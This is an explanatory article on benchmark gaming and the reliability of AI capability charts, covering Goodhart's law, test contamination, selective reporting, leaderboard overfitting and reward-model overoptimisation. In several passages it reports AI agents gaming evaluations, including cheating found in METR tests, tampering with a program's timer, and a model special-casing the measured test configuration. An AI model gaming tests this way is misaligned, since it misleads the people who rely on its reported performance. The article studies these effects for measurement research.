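# Benchmark gaming and the reliability of AI capability trends

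## What capability charts show and how a score can mislead

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A capability chart plots benchmark results, or a measure derived from them, against the models' release dates. Most of these charts rise steeply, and they have a wide audience. *How do you measure an AI boom?* (The Star, 2026) describes optimists who read the best-known chart as a sign that machines with general human ability are close, and safety advocates who read it as a warning of catastrophe. It also describes chief executives who have changed strategy because AI might one day replace whole departments.

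Capability means what a model can do on tasks of a given kind, including tasks outside the benchmark. Nobody can observe it directly, so capability charts plot benchmark scores instead. But developers also optimise their models for these benchmarks, which can make scores rise faster than capability. Researchers disagree about how much this has happened and whether the charts are still a sound basis for forecasts.

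### From tasks to a score

Benchmarks are older than the current generation of AI. Quanta Magazine, in *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), recounts two cases in which a benchmark result affected the whole field. In 1987, the first speech-recognition benchmark from DARPA, a US defence research agency, showed that the leading AI systems did no better than plain statistical methods, which helped cause a long decline in funding. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network far outscored its rivals on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning.

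The simplest score is the share of questions answered correctly, so a model that gets 150 of 200 right scores 75%. Scoring is more complicated for AI agents, which work through many steps with software tools. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the tasks used by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what advanced models can do. Most consist of written instructions, some starting files and a program that grades the outcome between 0 and 1. METR's staff launch six separate attempts at each task and then search the records for cheating, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Human reviewers check the suspicious attempts and decide the final grade.

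To take such a test, a model needs a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and compute budget used to run it, so the score depends on both the model and the harness. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR moved its tasks to new testing software, two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the same tasks than they had with the old software.

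The test items also have to stay out of the training data. A benchmark is a sample, so its 200 questions matter because they indicate how a model would do on many thousands of similar ones. That inference fails if the model was trained on those 200, because it may recite the answers without being able to work out others like them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the separation of test and training data a basic requirement of machine learning, but one that has become hard to verify now that developers train on so much text. METR keeps most of its tasks private for this reason.

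### Three kinds of chart

The simplest kind of chart shows the score on a single benchmark over time. It is easy to read, but benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. At that point, the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate the models, and the line flattens even if the models keep improving.

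A composite index gets round this by joining many benchmarks together. Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using an approach from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It borrows from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's steepness, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three at once from a large table of scores, in which models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones. The scale has no maximum and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

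Harder benchmarks can extend the index's trend line after easier ones have saturated. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. For the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI, Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 and a steepness of 0.21. With these values, the formula predicts scores of about 99% and 98%, too close to tell the two models apart. On an equally steep benchmark with a difficulty of 165, it predicts about 55% and 45%. However, adding harder benchmarks does not fix weaknesses in the scores used to calculate the index. Epoch AI itself warns that developers can optimise for certain benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate their models.

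METR's chart uses a different unit, human working time. The time horizon of a model is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that the model will complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. To find it, Kwa and colleagues first needed times for people. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and took the geometric mean of the successful ones as the length of each task. For 21 of the tasks they had no usable human time and made estimates. They then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to the successes and failures of each model:

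p = σ(β · (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

In this formula, p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR knows t and the outcome of each attempt, and uses regression to find the h and β that fit them best. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so the curve crosses 50% at h.

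Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, with logarithms to base 2, so that each doubling of task length lowers the input to σ by 0.6. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is σ(0.6 × 2) = σ(1.2), or about 77%. A four-hour task is two doublings above the horizon, so the rate is σ(−1.2), or about 23%. The predicted rate is 80% for tasks of about 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found about the same ratio in real models.

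A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the model works on them, and the model usually finishes much faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) reports similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight.

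The chart's vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 212 days, about seven months, for 2019 to early 2025. Later estimates are shorter, though METR regards time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

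It is unclear whether equal steps up any of these axes are equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that calling progress fast or slow requires a scale whose units always stand for the same amount, as degrees Celsius do, and that AI capability has no such scale. This objection would apply even if no benchmark were gamed, and METR's data give it some support. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that the step from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier for models than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

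### Goodhart's law

The general reason to doubt a score comes from monetary policy. Central banks had tried to guide policy with statistical relationships that had held in the past, but these broke down, most severely for the quantities the banks had chosen as targets. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, offered what became known as Goodhart's law as a humorous aside at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. As worded in *Money, Inflation and the Constitutional Position of the Central Bank* (Friedman and Goodhart, 2003), the law is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something.

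*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) stresses that the law concerns genuine regularities rather than flukes, and that these regularities depend on the institutions of their time. Similarly, scores on a benchmark of school mathematics problems may track general mathematical ability quite well while developers train on ordinary text, but stop tracking it once they begin to train for the problems.

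The American social scientist Donald Campbell independently formulated a similar law. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law. In AI, it would mean that benchmarks change what developers build as well as what they report, for example by drawing effort away from abilities that no popular benchmark covers.

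The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)* sets this sentence beside Goodhart's original, which describes only a tendency. Strathern's sentence omits that qualification and, read literally, would make every popular benchmark worthless. Applied to AI, the weaker form of the law implies that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, but does not specify how much or how soon.

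### Ways to raise a score

Benchmark targeting, which many researchers call benchmaxxing, is optimising a model for a benchmark without training on its test items. For instance, a company might generate thousands of new problems in the style of a mathematics benchmark and train its model on them. Some of the gain may be real, since practice on similar problems can teach mathematics, but the benchmark then overstates how good the model is at other kinds of mathematics.

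Contamination means that test items, or near copies of them, are in the training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, researchers asked ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to solve one problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The model answered, then wrote out the next four problems in the set with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. None of this was in its input. Contamination can be accidental, because public test questions circulate on the web, where developers collect training text.

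A model can also cheat during the test by exploiting the test environment or breaking the rules of the task. An agent asked to make a program run faster could tamper with the clock that times the program. METR found many cases of cheating when it evaluated GPT-5, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The training data may be clean in such cases, and new questions will not expose the cheating if the new test has the same loophole, so somebody has to look at how the model got its result.

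Selective reporting changes which results the public sees without changing the model or its answers. A developer might run a new model on twenty benchmarks and publish only the eight on which it did best. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick figures in this way, so it adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model did well.

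### The two questions in dispute

Critics of METR's chart suspect that much of the measured rise could be an artefact of benchmark gaming. *The latest AI scaling graph* argues that developers have probably aimed much of their recent training data at software benchmarks, so progress there may not carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. METR concedes part of this point in its note on limitations. It says that any task a computer can grade can also be used for training, which makes it hard to write gradable tasks that do not overstate what models can do.

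The other dispute is about whether the rise can continue. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. The extrapolation can fail even if every past score was accurate, for instance because developers run short of money or computing power. Gains that come partly from targeting the benchmark could also continue for years.

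Both disputes depend on the difference between two errors. A score can be too high (an error of level), or a trend can be too steep (an error of slope). The invented figures below illustrate this for a model's time horizon, with a straight-line projection to tasks of one working month (167 hours).

| | Two years ago | Today | Doubling time | Months until a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
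| True horizon | 15 min | 60 min | 12 months | 89 |
| Four times too high throughout | 60 min | 240 min | 12 months | 65 |
| Accurate at first, four times too high today | 15 min | 240 min | 6 months | 32 |

A constant exaggeration raises the whole line without changing its slope, so the forecast is two years early for any target. If the exaggeration grows over time, the estimated doubling time is wrong, and the forecast error grows the further ahead one looks. Today's reading is 240 minutes in both cases, so nobody can tell from the latest score alone which error is present.

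In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human completion times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant. By contrast, when METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days.

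Kwa and colleagues trust their slope more than any one model's horizon because, they argue, an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all the models in the same direction. That is a good defence against errors the models share, but a much weaker one against benchmark targeting, because a developer that trains harder for software tests every year inflates each new model's score more than the previous model's.

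## Theory: what optimising for a score does to a trend

Whether inflated scores make a trend too steep depends on how the inflation changes from one model to the next. It helps to split a score into three parts:

score = capability + distortion + noise

Capability here means the score, in benchmark points, that a model would get if the benchmark reflected its ability on that kind of task exactly. Distortion is any systematic gap between capability and the actual score, such as points gained from contamination or benchmark targeting. Noise is luck, such as which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and it averages out to zero over many tests. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) uses almost the same equation but divides the noise by a measure of the benchmark's validity. That measure falls as models outgrow the questions or developers learn to predict them, so an ageing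 benchmark gives noisier scores even if the distortion stays the same.

Changes in scores over time can be split in the same way. Suppose a new model scores 12 points more than its predecessor. If both scores contain 15 points of distortion, the distortion cancels out and the 12 points reflect capability, apart from noise. If the distortion grew from 15 points to 20, only about 7 of the 12 points reflect capability.

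### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising for a measure breaks its link with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several often operate together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score selects for the quality being measured and for anything else that raises the score, including luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone. The top model on a leaderboard is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in which questions were asked. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects because it affects every inexact measure.

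In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 5% of a benchmark's items. Up to 95%, a higher score indicates more ability. Above that, a model can gain points only by reproducing the errors. *Embedded Agency* describes this mechanism as harder to foresee than the regressional one, because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger.

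Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a cause of the score that does not affect the goal, or affects it less. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills, after which their results on two different tests agree less than before. A developer could similarly train a model to rule out implausible options in multiple-choice questions. The model's scores would rise on both medical and legal benchmarks without it learning any medicine or law.

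Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. For example, a developer who wants customers, and knows that they consult a leaderboard, can train on the benchmarks behind it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) analyses this as a rigged election, in which the datasets are the voters, the models are the candidates, and a developer wins over a voter by training on that dataset. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set of datasets that would put a given model on top. This offers little protection in practice, because the paper also computes the exact answer for specific collections of datasets.

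Regressional Goodhart works through the noise in the equation above, while the other three mechanisms work mostly through the distortion. The difference matters for trends because the effect of noise has fairly tight limits.

### How much luck can add

The size of the regressional effect follows from a short calculation. Let X be a model's capability, Z the noise and S = X + Z its score, and assume that X and Z are independent and normally distributed. The best estimate of capability is then a straight line in the score, with slope Cov(X, S) / Var(S). Since X and Z are independent, Cov(X, S) is simply Var(X), which gives:

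slope = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

In educational testing, this ratio is called the reliability of a test. Suppose capability varies among competing models with a standard deviation of 10 points, and noise has a standard deviation of 5. The reliability is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8, so a model that scores 10 points higher than another is, on average, 8 points more capable. Anyone who knows the reliability can make this correction, which is why *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to beat.

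Luck adds more when a developer can take several draws and show only the best. Say a company trains N variants of a model that are all equally capable, tests each one and publishes the top score. If each score has a normal error with standard deviation σ, then for any positive t the expected value of e^(t × maximum) is at most N × e^(t²σ²/2), because the largest of N positive terms cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms gives:

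expected maximum ≤ (ln N) / t + tσ² / 2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N) / σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). For 27 variants and a standard error of 10 points, this bound is about 26 points. Integrating over the distribution of the maximum gives the exact value, which is about 2.0 standard errors, or 20 points. The public would see a 20-point improvement even though no variant was better than any other. Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, has let developers test private variants in this way.

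This example assumes that the variants' errors are independent. Variants that answer the same questions have correlated errors, and a correlation of 0.75 would halve the gain to 10 points. Longer tests also reduce the gain. If a model gets half of 200 questions right, its score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of 27 independent variants would gain about 7 points. With 2,000 questions, the gain would drop to about 2 points.

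Measured corrections are in this lower range. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimated that selection inflates the leader's score by about 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points across 14 benchmarks. The estimate considers only the models on the leaderboard, so variants that developers tested but never published could add to the inflation.

This gain makes a trend steeper only if it grows over time. A company that tests 27 variants of every model adds roughly 20 points each time, so the slope doesn't change. If it tested 270 variants instead, the gain would rise only to about 28 points. Selection among equally good variants can therefore rank a model a place or two too high, but it could keep scores rising for years only if the number of variants grew explosively.

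### Reusing the same test

The calculation changes if developers look at each score before they build the next variant. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse, and the theory comes largely from machine-learning competitions. On Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, entrants predict hidden labels. They see their scores on one part of the test data during the contest, and another part decides the final ranking.

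*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) begins with the case in which k models are fixed in advance, so none is adapted to earlier test scores. On a test of n items, the chance that any score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2k × e^(−2ε²n). The error therefore grows only with √(log k / n), and a test can be reused for a great many such models and still be accurate. With 4,000 items and a 5% chance that any score falls outside the margin of error, that margin is about 2.1 percentage points for one model and 3.6 for a thousand.

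An adaptive entrant can do far more damage, and Blum and Hardt give a recipe that requires no machine learning at all:

1. Submit k lists of random guesses at yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each label, take a majority vote of the lists kept.

Each of these lists is right slightly more often than chance on the scored items, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The inflation is of the order of √(k / n). With 1,000 submissions and 4,000 scored labels, a normal approximation puts the final list at about 61% on the public leaderboard, though it would get 50% on fresh labels. The error has grown from 3.6 points to about 11. It grows with the square root of the number of submissions, while the non-adaptive margin grows with the square root of that number's logarithm.

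*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) cites results showing that no computationally efficient method lets an organiser keep all estimates accurate beyond roughly n² adaptive queries, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, avoids this limit by tracking only the best result so far. If a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, the entrant sees the new score, rounded. Otherwise the entrant sees the old best score again.

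The Ladder works because it reveals little information. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 there can be only about a hundred improvements, however many submissions arrive. This limits the number of feedback histories an entrant could see, so Blum and Hardt can apply the non-adaptive bound to all of them at once. The resulting error is of order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3). Hardt's later version adds random noise to the comparisons and improves the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). The best possible rate is n^(−1/2), which is achieved when models are fixed in advance.

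Overfitting in ordinary competitions has been far below the worst case. Blum and Hardt re-ran a Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and found that the Ladder and Kaggle's own system produced almost the same ranking, so there had been little overfitting to correct. For *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and were surprised to find little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest that overfitting is limited because people who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are in effect following the Ladder's rule. Quanta Magazine reports that Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they drove progress despite their flaws.

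AI systems may be less restrained than those entrants. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) had three leading models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, write programs for graphics processors. In each round, a model revised the current program, the test software timed the result on a few configurations, and the new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After the last round, Gallego ran the winner once on a configuration not used in the search. Of the 53 programs that had become at least 5% faster on the measured configurations, 16 (30%) did not carry the gain over to the new one.

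In one task, a parameter called d was 2 in every measured configuration, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for exactly that case. The program became about eight times as fast where d was 2, but ran 10% slower than the original on the new configuration, where d was 3. Nobody had asked the models to game the test. Of the 16 programs whose speedups did not carry over, two failed only because the hardware was already at its limit and left no room for a gain. The speedups in the other 37 programs did carry over.

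Gallego also proves that scores in such a search can be inflated by an amount of order √(k / N), where k is the number of bits of feedback and N is the number of test cases. The proof requires programs that can recognise which case they are running. These programs could read the configuration and faced only a few cases, whereas Kaggle entrants had to predict thousands of labels they could not see. The risk from reusing a test set is therefore greatest when the set is small and a model can identify its cases.

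### When the true result starts to fall

In the cases described so far, capability at worst stands still while the score rises, but it can also decline. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. They studied reward models. A reward model is a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and developers train the language model against it.

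Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the large one, and optimised answers for a small model's score. This score is the proxy, and corresponds to a benchmark score.

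They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training itself pushes the model towards answers with a high proxy score. The gold reward R followed a different formula for each:

best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far optimisation has moved the model's answers from where they began. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The coefficient α is the initial benefit of optimisation, and β is the rate at which further optimisation reduces it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α / (2β) for best-of-n sampling and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

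With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. At 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, it has fallen to 1.16. The proxy reward keeps rising roughly in proportion to d, so someone who saw only the proxy could not tell that the gold reward had peaked.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is good evidence that it does more than fit the original data. They also found that β shrank as the proxy got larger. The size of the model being optimised made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold reward, which was nearly the same for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

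Regressional Goodhart with normal noise cannot cause the decline, because the expected true value then rises linearly with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal Goodhart, since strong optimisation leads to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even where it no longer improves the answer.

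The distribution of the errors can have a similar effect. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) examines a measure equal to the goal plus a random discrepancy. A normally distributed discrepancy does little harm. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large discrepancies are relatively common, and among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse true result.

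Later work has extended these formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements replacing the gold reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data used to train the proxy. They derive that the achievable true reward grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons in that data and K is the divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds roughly log M, optimising harder therefore brings little further gain unless the proxy is trained on more comparisons.

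Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The √log M curve explained about 95% to 99% of the variation, although log M did about as well for the smallest proxies. Under either curve, protection grows slowly with more data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only about 40%.

The analogy between reward models and benchmarks has limits. Developers add data and computing power from one model to the next, so capability can keep rising even while they over-optimise for a test. The 2022 experiments also left out adversarial Goodhart, because Gao and colleagues thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the formulas might fail once models could. But the finding that the gap between the proxy and the truth widened as optimisation went on still applies to benchmarks,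 and a widening gap distorts the slope of a capability trend.

### How inflation changes a doubling time

For time horizons, it is easier to treat inflation as a multiplier:

measured horizon = true horizon × inflation factor

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add up. A quantity that doubles every T months grows at a rate of 1/T doublings per month, which gives:

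1 / T(measured) = 1 / T(true) + 1 / T(inflation)

A constant inflation factor never doubles, so the last term is zero and the measured doubling time is correct.

METR originally estimated a doubling time of about 7 months, and one of the shorter later estimates is 3.6 months. If the true doubling time stayed at 7 months and gaming explains the whole difference, then 1/T(inflation) is 1/3.6 − 1/7, or about 0.135 doublings per month. The inflation factor would then have to double about every 7.4 months, roughly tripling each year.

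That is a demanding requirement, because the exaggeration compounds. If the chart was accurate at the start, it would overstate horizons about 3-fold after one year, 9-fold after two and 29-fold after three. For a model with a measured horizon of 16 hours at the two-year mark, the true horizon would be about 1 hour 42 minutes. Developers would have to keep getting better at gaming the benchmark at a steady exponential rate.

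Distortion can grow for a while. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates companies that divide their investment between benchmarks and their customers' needs. A gap opens between scores and customer satisfaction when the benchmark weights things differently than customers do and companies learn from experience that spending on the benchmark raises scores faster. While they are learning this, the measured trend is too steep. Once every company has learned it, the inflation factor may level off, and the measured slope would return to the true one. A forecaster who fitted a line to the learning period would therefore overestimate later progress.

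On a percentage scale, inflation can also make a trend too flat. For example, suppose contamination lifts one model's score from a true 60% to 90%, and its successor's from a true 85% to 95%. The chart would show a gain of 5 points, though the true score rose by 25.

### What a retest should find

A retest uses new questions that match the old ones in kind and difficulty, so it removes any distortion tied to the old questions. If inflation is constant, the gap between scores on the two tests should be about the same for old and new models, at least when measured in horizons. If growing inflation has steepened the trend, the gap should be larger for each newer model.

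The required gaps are large enough to see. The table below again assumes a measured doubling time of 3.6 months and a chart that was accurate at the start. The last column shows how often a model released two years later would be expected to succeed on new tasks of the same length as the benchmark tasks it completes half the time. These rates are calculated from METR's curve, again with a β of 0.6.

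| True doubling time | Inflation doubles every | Growth of inflation per year | Inflation after two years | Success on new tasks after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | never | none | none | 50% |
| 4.5 months | 18 months | 1.6-fold | 2.5-fold | 31% |
| 5 months | 12.9 months | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold | 25% |
| 7 months | 7.4 months | 3.1-fold | 9.4-fold | 13% |

A fall from 50% to 13% would be hard to miss with even a hundred new tasks, but distinguishing a true doubling time of 4.5 months from one of 5 months would take many more tasks.

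Part of any drop in scores on new questions is unrelated to gaming, because researchers tend to retest models that did well, and these were partly lucky the first time. If a benchmark's reliability is 0.8, a leader's 10-point advantage should shrink to about 8 points on new questions even if its developer did not game the benchmark. This effect should be similar for every year's leaders, so a drop that grows with each generation is better evidence of gaming than a drop alone.

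A score can be distorted even when the gap between the original test and the retest is small. The developer who taught a model to rule out implausible options would gain just as much on new multiple-choice questions, so the retest would miss the effect. The same problem arises when the retest is predictable. In three of Gallego's tasks, the instructions accidentally revealed the final configuration. Some models wrote special code for it and passed the check with large gains, but that code no longer appeared when Gallego removed the information. Retests are therefore good at exposing memorised questions, but they give only a minimum estimate of the total distortion. Finding the rest requires comparisons with different kinds of tasks, including real work.

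Theory cannot give the size of the effect in practice. The adaptive bounds allow errors that hardly appeared in a hundred Kaggle competitions, and the coefficients of Gao and colleagues are specific to reward models, so they cannot be applied to programming or mathematics benchmarks. The doubling-time equation holds whether inflation triples every year or is zero. To find out how large the effect is, researchers have to train models towards a benchmark on purpose and measure how much of the gain carries over to other tests, or retest models that developers have already released.

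## Experiments that train models towards a benchmark

In the simplest of these experiments, a researcher trains a copy of a model towards a benchmark and compares it with the original on that benchmark and on other tasks. The gain reflects capability to the extent that it carries over to the other tasks, and the rest is distortion. In most published results, only part of the gain carries over.

### Near copies of test items

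Developers filter test items out of their training data mainly by searching for matching text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for what such filters miss. They define a semantic duplicate as a training item that is worded differently from a test item but has the same underlying solution, so that a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. They call training on these duplicates soft contamination.

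Researchers searched 1% of the pretraining text and all the data from later training stages, about 260 gigabytes, for Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. Software ranked the training texts by similarity to each test item, and a language model judged whether the closest matches were duplicates. The model found at least one duplicate for every exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and for 76% of the problems from the programming-contest site CodeForces. All the standard filters together removed 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and under 1% of the MBPP duplicates.

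The judge checked hundreds of candidates per test item, so even a low false-alarm rate could give many items a spurious duplicate. It wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the hand-labelled non-duplicates, so a stronger model re-checked the pairs it accepted. False alarms are unlikely to explain the MBPP result, because about 40% of the closest matches there were duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues measured how training on near copies of benchmark items affects scores. They split three benchmarks in half, trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on near copies of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related control benchmark. MuSR contains reasoning problems set in stories, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with ranges covering several ways of producing the near copies.

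| Benchmark and training data | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66 | 88 | 87 | 28, 28 |
| MuSR, near copies | 66 | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28, 28–30 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 37 | 48 | 43 | 50, 50 |
| ZebraLogic, near copies | 37 | 28–39 | 28–37 | 50, 49–51 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46 | 63 | 49 | 55, 49 |
| MBPP, near copies | 46 | 55 | 54 | 55, 67 |

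The model improved as much on unseen MuSR items as on seen ones, so it had become better at MuSR problems in general rather than simply memorising answers. It did not become better at the detective puzzles in the control benchmark, and Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items but were not duplicates left accuracy at 65% to 69%, so similarity alone does not explain the gain.

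The controls are a weak point. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the detective puzzles, so a real improvement in reasoning might not show there. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. Olmo 3's original training data also contained about half of ZebraLogic's test set word for word. The best-matched control was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. Training on near copies of MBPP raised the HumanEval score by 12 points, and at least some of that gain was real programming skill.

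A further experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates per test item. From the MBPP search, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They therefore replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with near copies of MuSR items, four for each of 125 seen items. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the unseen half was higher than with clean data by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5-9B, and by 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B. The Olmo 3 result is the least certain, because its two versions did about equally well after five passes and roughly half of the later gap arose because the clean version got worse.

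The dose comes from simple Python exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the search found no near copies of MuSR. The experiment therefore shows the effect such a dose can have, but it does not show that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high.

Spiesberger and colleagues describe benchmark gains as "confounded (and so partially shallow)" rather than illusory. A higher score may come from better reasoning, near copies or both, and the two cannot be distinguished from the score alone. They concede that a model could be useful even if its generalisation were largely shallow, provided developers include enough common tasks in the training data. They suspect that soft contamination has grown along with training sets, which would steepen trends, but they did not compare generations of models.

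### From fixing issues to other programming tasks

Benchmark targeting is broader than soft contamination, because the developer trains on a type of task rather than on copies of particular items. The best-studied case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model receives a description of an issue, such as a bug, and must change the program so that hidden tests pass.

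Nearly half of these problems (46%) come from one project, the web framework Django. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) reasoned that if training for SWE-bench teaches a model to work with large programs, it should also help with other tasks in Django. They built three tests from Django's code: writing a method (a small unit of a program) from its description, completing a half-written method, and repairing a broken one. They also used LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of self-contained algorithm problems.

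Shibaev and colleagues then tested seven public models that other groups had fine-tuned on records of issue fixing. These models scored 13 to 33 points higher than their base models on SWE-bench, but on the four other tests, scores fell in 18 of the 28 comparisons and rose in 10. The researchers also fine-tuned two base models on each Django task separately. All six fine-tuned models improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but scores on other tasks fell in 13 of 18 comparisons.

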